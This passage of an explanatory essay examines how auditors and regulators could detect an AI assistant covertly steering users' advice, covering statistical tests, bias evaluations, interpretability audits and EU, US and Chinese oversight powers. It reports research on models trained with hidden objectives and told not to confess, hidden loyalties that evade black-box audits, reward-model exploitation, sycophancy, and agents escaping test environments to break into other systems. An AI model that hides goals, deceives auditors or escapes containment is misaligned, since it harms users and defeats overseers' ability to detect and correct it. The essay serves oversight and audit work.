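The auditor needs about 9,800 answers from each version, or 19,600 altogether. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

| Share favouring staying at work, new version | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 70% | 90 |

An afternoon of testing would reveal a crude tilt in an AI's advice, but detecting a slight one requires a well-organised project. A slight tilt could still matter if enough people asked for advice. If a million workers asked about a strike, raising the share of answers favouring one side from 50% to 52% would change at least 20,000 recommendations.

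The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 9,800 times measures the lean on that question but not on others. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which tests for political bias, allows for this by treating answers built from the same template as related when calculating margins of error. A study that ignored the problem would report margins of error that are far too narrow.

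An auditor who ran the comparison every day for a year at the 5% significance level would expect about 18 false alarms even if nobody had altered the assistant. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with fresh answers before announcing an alarming result.

### Rare answers and false alarms

The ten transcripts could be genuine but unlike the advice most people receive. Suppose the assistant accidentally urges obedience in one out of 100,000 conversations. If it has 10 million conversations a day, it will produce about 100 such transcripts daily, which is more than the ten the publisher needed.

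A random sample of conversations would show how common steering is. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations include no steering, an investigator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that steering is rarer than that takes a larger sample. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so investigators use automated detectors.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is steered. A detector catches 95% of the steered conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would give these results:

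| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. There are so many ordinary conversations that even a detector that sounds accurate raises far more false alarms than correct ones. If someone published ten of its alarms, chosen at random, all ten would most likely be innocent conversations.

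Counting the alarms doesn't help much either. The detector would flag 5,000 conversations if there were no steering and 5,090 if there were, so a slight error in the auditor's estimate of its false-alarm rate could hide widespread steering or create the appearance of it. Narrowing the search works better. If the auditor examines only conversations about strikes, and one in ten of them is steered, about 68% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. People should then read the flagged conversations, since a second automated detector may well share the first one's mistakes.

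OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives the closest thing to a public estimate of how common biased answers are. OpenAI ran an automated grader on a representative sample of real ChatGPT responses and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed signs of political bias. False alarms can't have been common when the grader flagged so few responses, so the main doubt is how many biased answers it missed.

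The estimate is also a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that United Nations University reported, 0.01% would be 250,000 responses a day. OpenAI's figure is reasonable evidence against a strong political tilt across the whole service at that time. It provides little evidence about slanted advice on wages or health, which the grader didn't check for.

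### Questions that differ by one name

Comparing versions of an assistant would not reveal steering if the operator had tuned every version that outsiders can reach. Matched questions avoid this problem because they require only one version. The tester writes two questions identical except for one name, such as a party, an employer or a government, and looks for consistent differences between the answers. For example, a tester could ask about joining a strike at the company that makes the assistant and about joining an identical strike at a rival.

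Some swaps change the correct answer. American federal employees can't lawfully strike, so if an assistant gives a postal worker and a warehouse worker different advice about striking, the difference may simply reflect the law. Abboud and colleagues avoided this problem by writing hypothetical conflicts between countries and reversing the roles. For example, Russia might attack Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attack Russia in the other, with the other facts unchanged. They gave seven open models 5,600 such pairs and asked them to classify the act under the law, rate its severity or defend one of the countries. An AI judge then scored each pair of answers from 0, for equal treatment, to 15.

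All seven models were more uneven about countries in conflict or political tension than about the controls, which were fictional or uncontested countries. GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, scored 4.53 on the contested pairs and 3.75 on the controls, so most of its unevenness was ordinary inconsistency. Even rewording a question's opening sentence produced substantial differences. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that baseline for contested pairs and 0.57 for controls, so an auditor without a baseline would have greatly overstated the bias.

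A lean could come from associations in the training text, from safety rules, or from the model's estimate of how plausible a scenario is, so Abboud and colleagues do not treat it as proof of intent. One of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of contested pairs, which accounted for much of its high score. A lean in advice about strikes would be more suspicious if the assistant discouraged strikes at one employer but gave neutral advice about comparable firms. That pattern would fit loyalty to the employer better than general caution, which would affect advice about all the firms.

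Steering could also depend on who is asking. To check, testers can open accounts with different profiles and histories and ask the same question from each. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as union membership, make 1,024 possible profiles, so collecting 9,800 answers for each profile would take more than 10 million answers. If the testers instead assign all ten traits to accounts at random, about 19,600 answers in total can measure a two-point effect of each trait, because roughly half the answers will come from accounts with that trait. This design would still miss a lean that appears only for a rare combination of traits, such as young union members in one town.

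Published evidence on such profiles is limited. Abboud and colleagues had users state a nationality. This often changed the answers but produced only a small net tendency to favour the user's country. Testers can easily miss the relevant trait, as an example with a planted bias shows. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An AI investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered this. With a tool that generated likely users of the model, it noticed that many claimed to work at Anthropic, and it found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts.

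### What developers count as even-handed

Some developers run matched tests on their own assistants. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending Republican health policy, and the other for an essay defending Democratic health policy. The test defines fair treatment as giving both sides equally deep, engaged and well-supported help. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

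Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and two Claude models scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as very small. It tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but Gemini and GPT-5 without one, so the test conditions didn't exactly match public use. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for the newer Sonnet 4.6.

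OpenAI's test instead expects a model to keep its facts, reasoning and coverage the same whatever the user's politics, though it may match the user's tone. The test has about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political positions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader deducts marks for dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, with more on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

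A model can do well on one definition and badly on another. For example, it can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when a user asks which is right, so Grok 4's 96% does not necessarily contradict the *New York Times* finding that xAI's prompts had moved many of Grok's answers to the right. A test that never reveals who the user is would also miss the pattern that Timoneda found in Grok.

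The graders are another weakness. Anthropic used a Claude model, and OpenAI used a GPT-5 model. Anthropic's grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements, higher than the 85% agreement Anthropic observed among people. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

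Other research found AI judges less dependable when they had to decide which side an answer favoured. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral only 61% to 72% of the time. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a deliberately balanced answer, and they scored it 15.5 on average, on a scale where zero meant balanced and positive numbers meant left-leaning. Disagreement between judges mostly adds noise, which a larger sample can overcome, but a larger sample would not remove a bias that all the judges share.

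Both developers focused their tests on American politics. OpenAI left out answers that depend on web search, where outsiders can plant text, and Anthropic tested single replies, although a model's direct answers can differ from its advice in conversation. Neither test measures personal guidance. The six true sentences about the strike would break OpenAI's rule against one-sided coverage, but a grader would recognize this only if it knew that a strike fund existed and that the answer should have mentioned it. A test of personal guidance would therefore need specialists to list beforehand what a fair answer must include.

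### Records and internals

To show that a lean is deliberate, an investigator has to learn what people inside the company wanted. Instructions for graders to prefer answers that discourage strikes would be strong evidence. So would a manager's approval of a batch of training examples that all favor the employer. Messages showing that engineers were surprised by the lean and tried to remove it would count against the accusation. Finding nothing would also count against it, but only if the records were complete.

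A simpler check is to run the same model without its usual system prompt. If the lean disappears, the prompt is probably responsible, as it was in the *Times* test of Grok. If the lean remains, it probably comes from training. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect how even-handed a model is, and it publishes the one for its Claude app, so outsiders can at least try this comparison with Claude.

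White-box auditors can also examine the model itself. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an exercise from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what aim its makers had hidden in it. Three teams found the aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. A skilled audit can therefore uncover a hidden aim, but each human team could attempt the exercise only once, because afterwards they knew the answer.

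Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Using ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

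The best black-box tool raised this to 58%. Tools that read the model's internal activity generally helped less, but they were valuable in some cases. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity into components that researchers can try to match with topics. On a model that secretly argued against AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from one of 16 attempts to eight of 16. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22%.

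These figures are a poor guide to what a member of the public could detect. The best black-box tools needed more control over the input than a chat window allows, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits missed a hidden allegiance when the auditors didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. So if outside questioning finds nothing, that is weak evidence that an assistant has no secret loyalty.

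Forethought's list of open research questions on secret loyalties includes whether examining a model's internals would do much better. Even a tool that found a preference for one employer inside a model couldn't show who had put it there, so an accusation of steering would still depend on the training data and the company's documents.

### Measuring the effect on people

Testing the last step in the accusation requires a randomised comparison of versions. Some users would get the assistant as it is, and others a version without the suspected lean. Researchers would compare what the two groups did about the strike, the landlord or the school. Companies already run similar comparisons before an update, but they usually measure whether users like the new version. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its assistant flatter users, did well on that measure.

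The sample would have to be very large. In the earlier arithmetic, the tilt changed 5% of recommendations, and one in ten of those changed what someone did, so the groups would differ by half a percentage point. If about half the workers would have gone to work anyway, detecting a rise from 50% to 50.5% takes roughly 157,000 people in each group. The operator of a popular assistant could easily run a test that large, but a university could not.

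A better design would need far fewer people. Researchers could generate answers from both versions for each participant, keep only the participants whose two answers recommend different things, and randomly choose which answer each of them sees. The expected difference would rise to ten percentage points, so 385 people in each group would be enough. About 15,400 people would have to ask for advice to find these 770, but most would receive the advice they would have got anyway. If the trial found no difference, that would be strong evidence against the accusation, but only for the kind of decision the trial covered.

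A difference between the groups wouldn't show that the influence was improper, because good advice changes decisions too. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for judging influence on political opinions, based on deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again. Hewitt and colleagues regard this as a legitimate way to change people's minds. If talking to an assistant moves opinion in the same direction as the polls do, they count that as initial evidence that its influence is fair. The approach is attractive because people who disagree about taxes can still agree on the process.

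Researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six assistants and one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The six assistants had similar effects, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each assistant, too few to detect a slight lean in one assistant.

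The assistants' influence differed from deliberation in one respect. In the polls, views had moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. After the conversations, views were slightly more spread out and the gap had not narrowed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but they didn't test this. The increase in spread was also not clearly larger than in the travel group.

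Agreement with the polls is a limited defence against an accusation of steering. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could push opinion in the same direction as the polls by quite different means. It could also match the polls on 64 proposals and reverse opinion on the one its maker cared about, and the overall correlation would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large departures from the polls one at a time, and consider those that benefit the company especially concerning. But an assistant's effect on opinion may also differ from the polls because it gave people better information than the organisers did.

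A deliberative poll cannot establish whether a particular worker should join a strike, so a trial of personal guidance could instead use the rough test in Claude's constitution, which is whether people would be upset to learn how someone had influenced them. After the participants had acted, researchers would show them both versions of the advice and explain the difference. If most of those who had read the six sentences about the strike felt misled, that would be good evidence against the company. If they didn't mind and said they would have gone to work on Monday anyway, that would be evidence in its favour.

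## Who has the access and the duty to check

Anyone investigating the ten transcripts would soon need records that only the company holds. As of December 2026, the strongest legal powers to demand them belong to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of large models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Both have sent questions to AI companies this year, mainly about security incidents.

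| Material | Who can obtain it | Rule or promise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Anyone, for the Claude app and Grok; investigators, for others | Voluntary publication; legal demands | Businesses that build on a model can keep their own prompts confidential |
| Version history | The Commission and the FTC | Information requests under the AI Act; FTC demands | Companies don't announce every change to the public |
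| Conversation logs | Each user, for their own; courts and the FTC, in a case | Data protection law; court orders; FTC demands | Outsiders can't routinely draw a random sample |
| Training data | Anyone, in summary; the Commission, in more detail | AI Act | A summary is too coarse to reveal a batch of slanted examples |
| Model weights | Anyone, for open models; the Commission, for closed ones | The developer's choice; AI Act | Weights don't show who wanted a lean |
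| Results of internal trials | The Commission, the FTC and auditors the company hires | AI Act; FTC demands; White House Accord | Companies choose which results the public sees |

### The European Union

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, under certain conditions. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

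If the warehouse worker lived in Europe, leaving the strike fund out of the answer might well count as impairing her ability to decide. The ban's other conditions would be harder to meet. Her lawyer would have to show that she would otherwise have joined the strike, which no transcript can show, and that staying at work harmed her significantly. A company that slightly nudged a million people could escape the ban because each person lost little, although the ban also covers harm to groups.

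A newer ban in the same article, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce it, and that individuals can complain to them or go straight to court. Presumably someone could use the same routes against a manipulative assistant. But the worker has no reason to complain about an answer that seemed helpful, unlike people who receive such an image and know that something is wrong.

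The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the steering of a population. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the EU AI Act's requirements by other means. A developer that signs carries out the assessment itself. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart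 Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop the capacity to verify those declarations.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to do some of that verification. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever the company is based, restrict access to the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing to supply information or, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

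Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model only if the company's answers don't establish whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly the risk that a highly capable model could cause serious harm across the EU. Large-scale steering could qualify, particularly since the code of practice lists manipulation as a systemic risk.

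Once an evaluation begins, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows inspectors to ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also have the company switch off logging of what they do, which would make it harder for a dishonest company to recognise an audit and have the model behave well while it lasts. The regulation's list does not mention users' conversations or staff messages, so the Commission would probably have to obtain those through a separate request for information.

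So far, the European Commission's AI Office has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the largest companies were asked how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites unnamed sources, quoted by Bloomberg, who say formal investigations could begin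 in December or January.

None of the questions reported so far concerns slanted advice. Virkkunen also told ECO that the Commission had learned of some of the break-ins from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If the Commission can miss an intrusion that has an obvious victim, it is unlikely to notice a slight slant in private answers about wages unless an employee reports it.

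### Data for researchers

A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest online services. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot that the European Commission has placed in this category, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI will need a yearly outside audit, a public archive of advertisements, and a process for giving data to researchers whom the authorities have vetted. The Commission's press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so as of December it does not yet have to meet these requirements.

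It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, and the Commission classified the service as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use the chat function, which often answers without searching. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks anyway. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission will be able to investigate such related systems "where applicable". The law would probably cover ChatGPT's answer to the worker's question about the strike if ChatGPT searched the web first, but might not if it relied only on its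 training.

The law lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, including harm to elections, public health and mental well-being, and to check what OpenAI does about those risks. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That works well for a social network, where anyone can read the posts, but it excludes private conversations with ChatGPT.

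Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A study of slanted advice would be harder, because researchers would need to know what the assistant told people about their own lives. The Commission has not designated Claude. It designated X, where Grok's public replies appear, in 2023, but Grok's private conversations raise the same questions as ChatGPT's.

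### The United States

American law gives outsiders less access, and the main federal arrangement is voluntary, so companies can legally ignore its checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to assess it, and appoints an independent committee of its board to read the reports.

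The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. It also mentions the "alignment" of models, which could include a hidden loyalty. It does not mention manipulation or advice, so an auditor could follow it without testing what an assistant tells people about, for example, a strike.

On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed dates for parts of the plan, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold the first board review by then.

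The FTC can compel answers, and its spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reports that the agency sent the demands on 14 October and that each is more than 50 pages long. They ask for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

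The marketing documents could matter for steering even though the inquiry began with security. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it can hold a company to its public promises. OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and xAI describes Grok as politically neutral. If internal records showed that either company knew its claim was false, the FTC might have a case even without a law on AI manipulation. Its case would be weaker against a company that had promised nothing, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

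States are adding their own rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions safety audits in Illinois and new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. It also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes outside evaluation. Whether these checks would cover personal advice depends on what each law counts as a safety risk.

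The federal rule that comes closest to addressing hidden slant is an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This disclosure requirement covers steering, but it applies only to models that the government buys, and the disclosures go to the purchasing agency, so a worker who uses the same company's public app does not benefit directly.

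### China

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published by the internet regulator in December 2025 proposed to stop providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Under the draft, services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. It covered services that imitate a human personality and engage with users emotionally, so an assistant that only answers questions might fall outside it.

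The draft also called for training data that reflects core socialist values. A regulator applying both requirements would have to stop an AI companion from manipulating its users while ensuring that it had learned the state's preferred values. The regulator may well protect people from a company that exploits their loneliness to sell subscriptions, but it is poorly placed to object when an assistant directs a discontented worker to the state-run union.

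### What companies have promised

Some of the most useful material, including the system prompts for Grok and the Claude app, is public only because companies chose to release it, and they can withdraw it whenever they like. OpenAI's published rules and Claude's constitution differ in that they are promises about how an assistant should behave.

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company could see changes to prompts and training as they happen, which a yearly audit would miss. But the pledges arose from concern about how fast AI is advancing, and they give nobody a specific duty to look for slanted advice. A company that invites evaluators can also decide what they see and when they leave, unless it signs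 those rights away. The evaluators' freedom to publish findings that embarrass their host will be a better test of the pledges than the number of evaluators admitted.

### Private conversations

A random sample of conversations would be the best evidence of how common slanted advice is, but in many conversations people discuss their diagnoses, debts and marital problems. Sharing the sample with an auditor could expose people who had nobody else to ask.

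The number that anyone would have to read is fairly small. As the earlier calculation showed, 3,000 random conversations without any steering would rule out a rate above about one in 1,000. If 6% of conversations seek personal guidance, as on Claude, software would have to screen about 50,000 to find 3,000 of that kind:

3,000 / 0.06 = 50,000

The screening could run on the company's computers, and auditors would read only the 3,000, after the company had removed names and addresses. A person's illness, job and town may still be enough to identify them. The company would also need to prove that it had drawn the sample fairly, for example by letting the auditors choose the random numbers.

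A federal judge has already ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright suit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against it. The order shows that a court can compel access to private logs on a large scale. It also shows that users have little say, since the people in those conversations were not parties to the case.

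A more private method is to let only totals leave the company. Anthropic's studies of guidance used software to classify conversations and published the counts. An accused company could hardly clear itself this way, because it would be doing the counting. An auditor could reduce that problem by writing the criteria and secretly planting a few hundred slanted conversations through ordinary accounts. If the company's software counted far fewer slanted conversations than the auditor planted, the auditor would know the count was unreliable.

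Users can also volunteer their conversations, as in the four-country study described earlier, and auditors can open their own accounts. Both methods protect everyone else's privacy, but they are likely to miss the most sensitive conversations.

The US government is building a chatbot into America.gov, its website for federal services, and Crowell & Moring report that the programme requires contractors to have a "zero data retention policy". A contractor that keeps no conversations can't leak them, sell them or hand them to the police, but it also can't show an investigator what the chatbot told people last month. Digitally signed replies would let individual users prove what the chatbot told them, but would not give anyone a random sample of its conversations.

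### Auditors who depend on the company

Under the White House Accord, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. National Law Review notes that the accord sets no standard for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly firm, limit the questions it asks, and announce that it had passed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The gap is real, though Desai has an interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI audits.

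An audit can be sound even if the company being audited pays for it. Companies pay the accountants who check their financial statements, and the Digital Services Act makes platforms pay for their yearly audits. But the Act bars auditors who sold the platform other services in the previous year, prohibits fees that depend on the result, and requires the platform to publish a version of the report.

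The Commission has more control over the experts it appoints for evaluations under the AI Act. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with the company under investigation, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically exclude an expert. The Commission probably needs that flexibility, because few people outside the industry know how to examine the internals of a large model, and many of those who do have worked for a developer.

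Governments could weaken the link further by charging every large developer a fee to fund auditors whom a regulator assigns. A developer would then gain nothing by looking for a lenient firm. Rotating auditors would help too, although each new one would take time to learn the company's systems. Auditors also need the right to report a serious finding without the company's consent. An employee who knows that an auditor saw only what management wanted it to see can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower channel.

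Secrecy limits all these remedies. The experts the European Commission appoints must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission generally may not disclose those it obtains in proceedings. This protects weights and source code from theft. But the public must then trust the Commission's conclusion, much as it now trusts the company's, unless the published decision explains what the inspectors tested and found.

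### A government that wants the tilt

An auditor who is independent of the company offers no protection if the body that appoints the auditor wants the advice slanted. In China, the state sets the values that assistants must uphold and also supervises their makers. Democratic governments have less control, but they can influence companies through purchasing. In the 2025 US order on federal AI purchases, the administration called diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and made its own idea of neutrality a condition of winning federal business. A later administration could redefine neutrality to suit itself.

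Some of this influence is also hard to see. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government was withholding its framework for frontier models from the public, which annoyed smaller developers. There is no evidence that the framework calls for slanted answers, but outsiders can't check. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. If the White House wanted a favour from an AI company, the official investigating that company would also be helping to set federal AI policy.

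The government commissions the America.gov chatbot and can decide how it answers, so it would depend less on a company's cooperation. The site is to cover most federal services that more than 100,000 people a year use online. Someone who asks the chatbot about a disability benefit might get an accurate answer that omits the right to appeal. The omission would save the government money, and the person would have little reason to suspect it.

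Having several auditors makes a government's tilt harder to hide, provided they don't all answer to the same authority. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each auditor has a 40% chance of detecting a particular tilt. If three of them work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

If all three use the same test, or fear losing the same government licence, the chance stays near 40%. The United States already has some of this independence. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety, according to Curi. A foreign regulator can also investigate what a domestic one prefers to ignore, though it may come under pressure. Newsit notes that formal EU investigations could worsen relations with Washington, and that Trump has accused the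 EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Researchers can check open models without anyone's permission. They can keep an old version of a model and compare it with later ones, and some of them work abroad, beyond the government's reach. But a model may already be slanted when its developer releases it, and most people will keep using hosted apps, whose operators can add instructions that slant a sound model's answers.

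A choice of providers protects people even if no one can prove that an assistant is steering them, but it mainly protects them against a single company. If a government's rules made every assistant on sale steer its users, a worker involved in a strike would need an assistant from a country whose government has no interest in the strike, and her own government could block that assistant.

If a company has introduced a slant, rival assistants and an inspector with the Commission's powers are probably the best combination for exposing it, because the company controls neither. A government can influence both, so copies of open models held abroad and auditors who answer to courts, states or foreign regulators are more likely to expose a slant that a government has introduced. To get honest advice, people in that country also need to be free to publish the auditors' findings and to use an assistant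 their government does not control.
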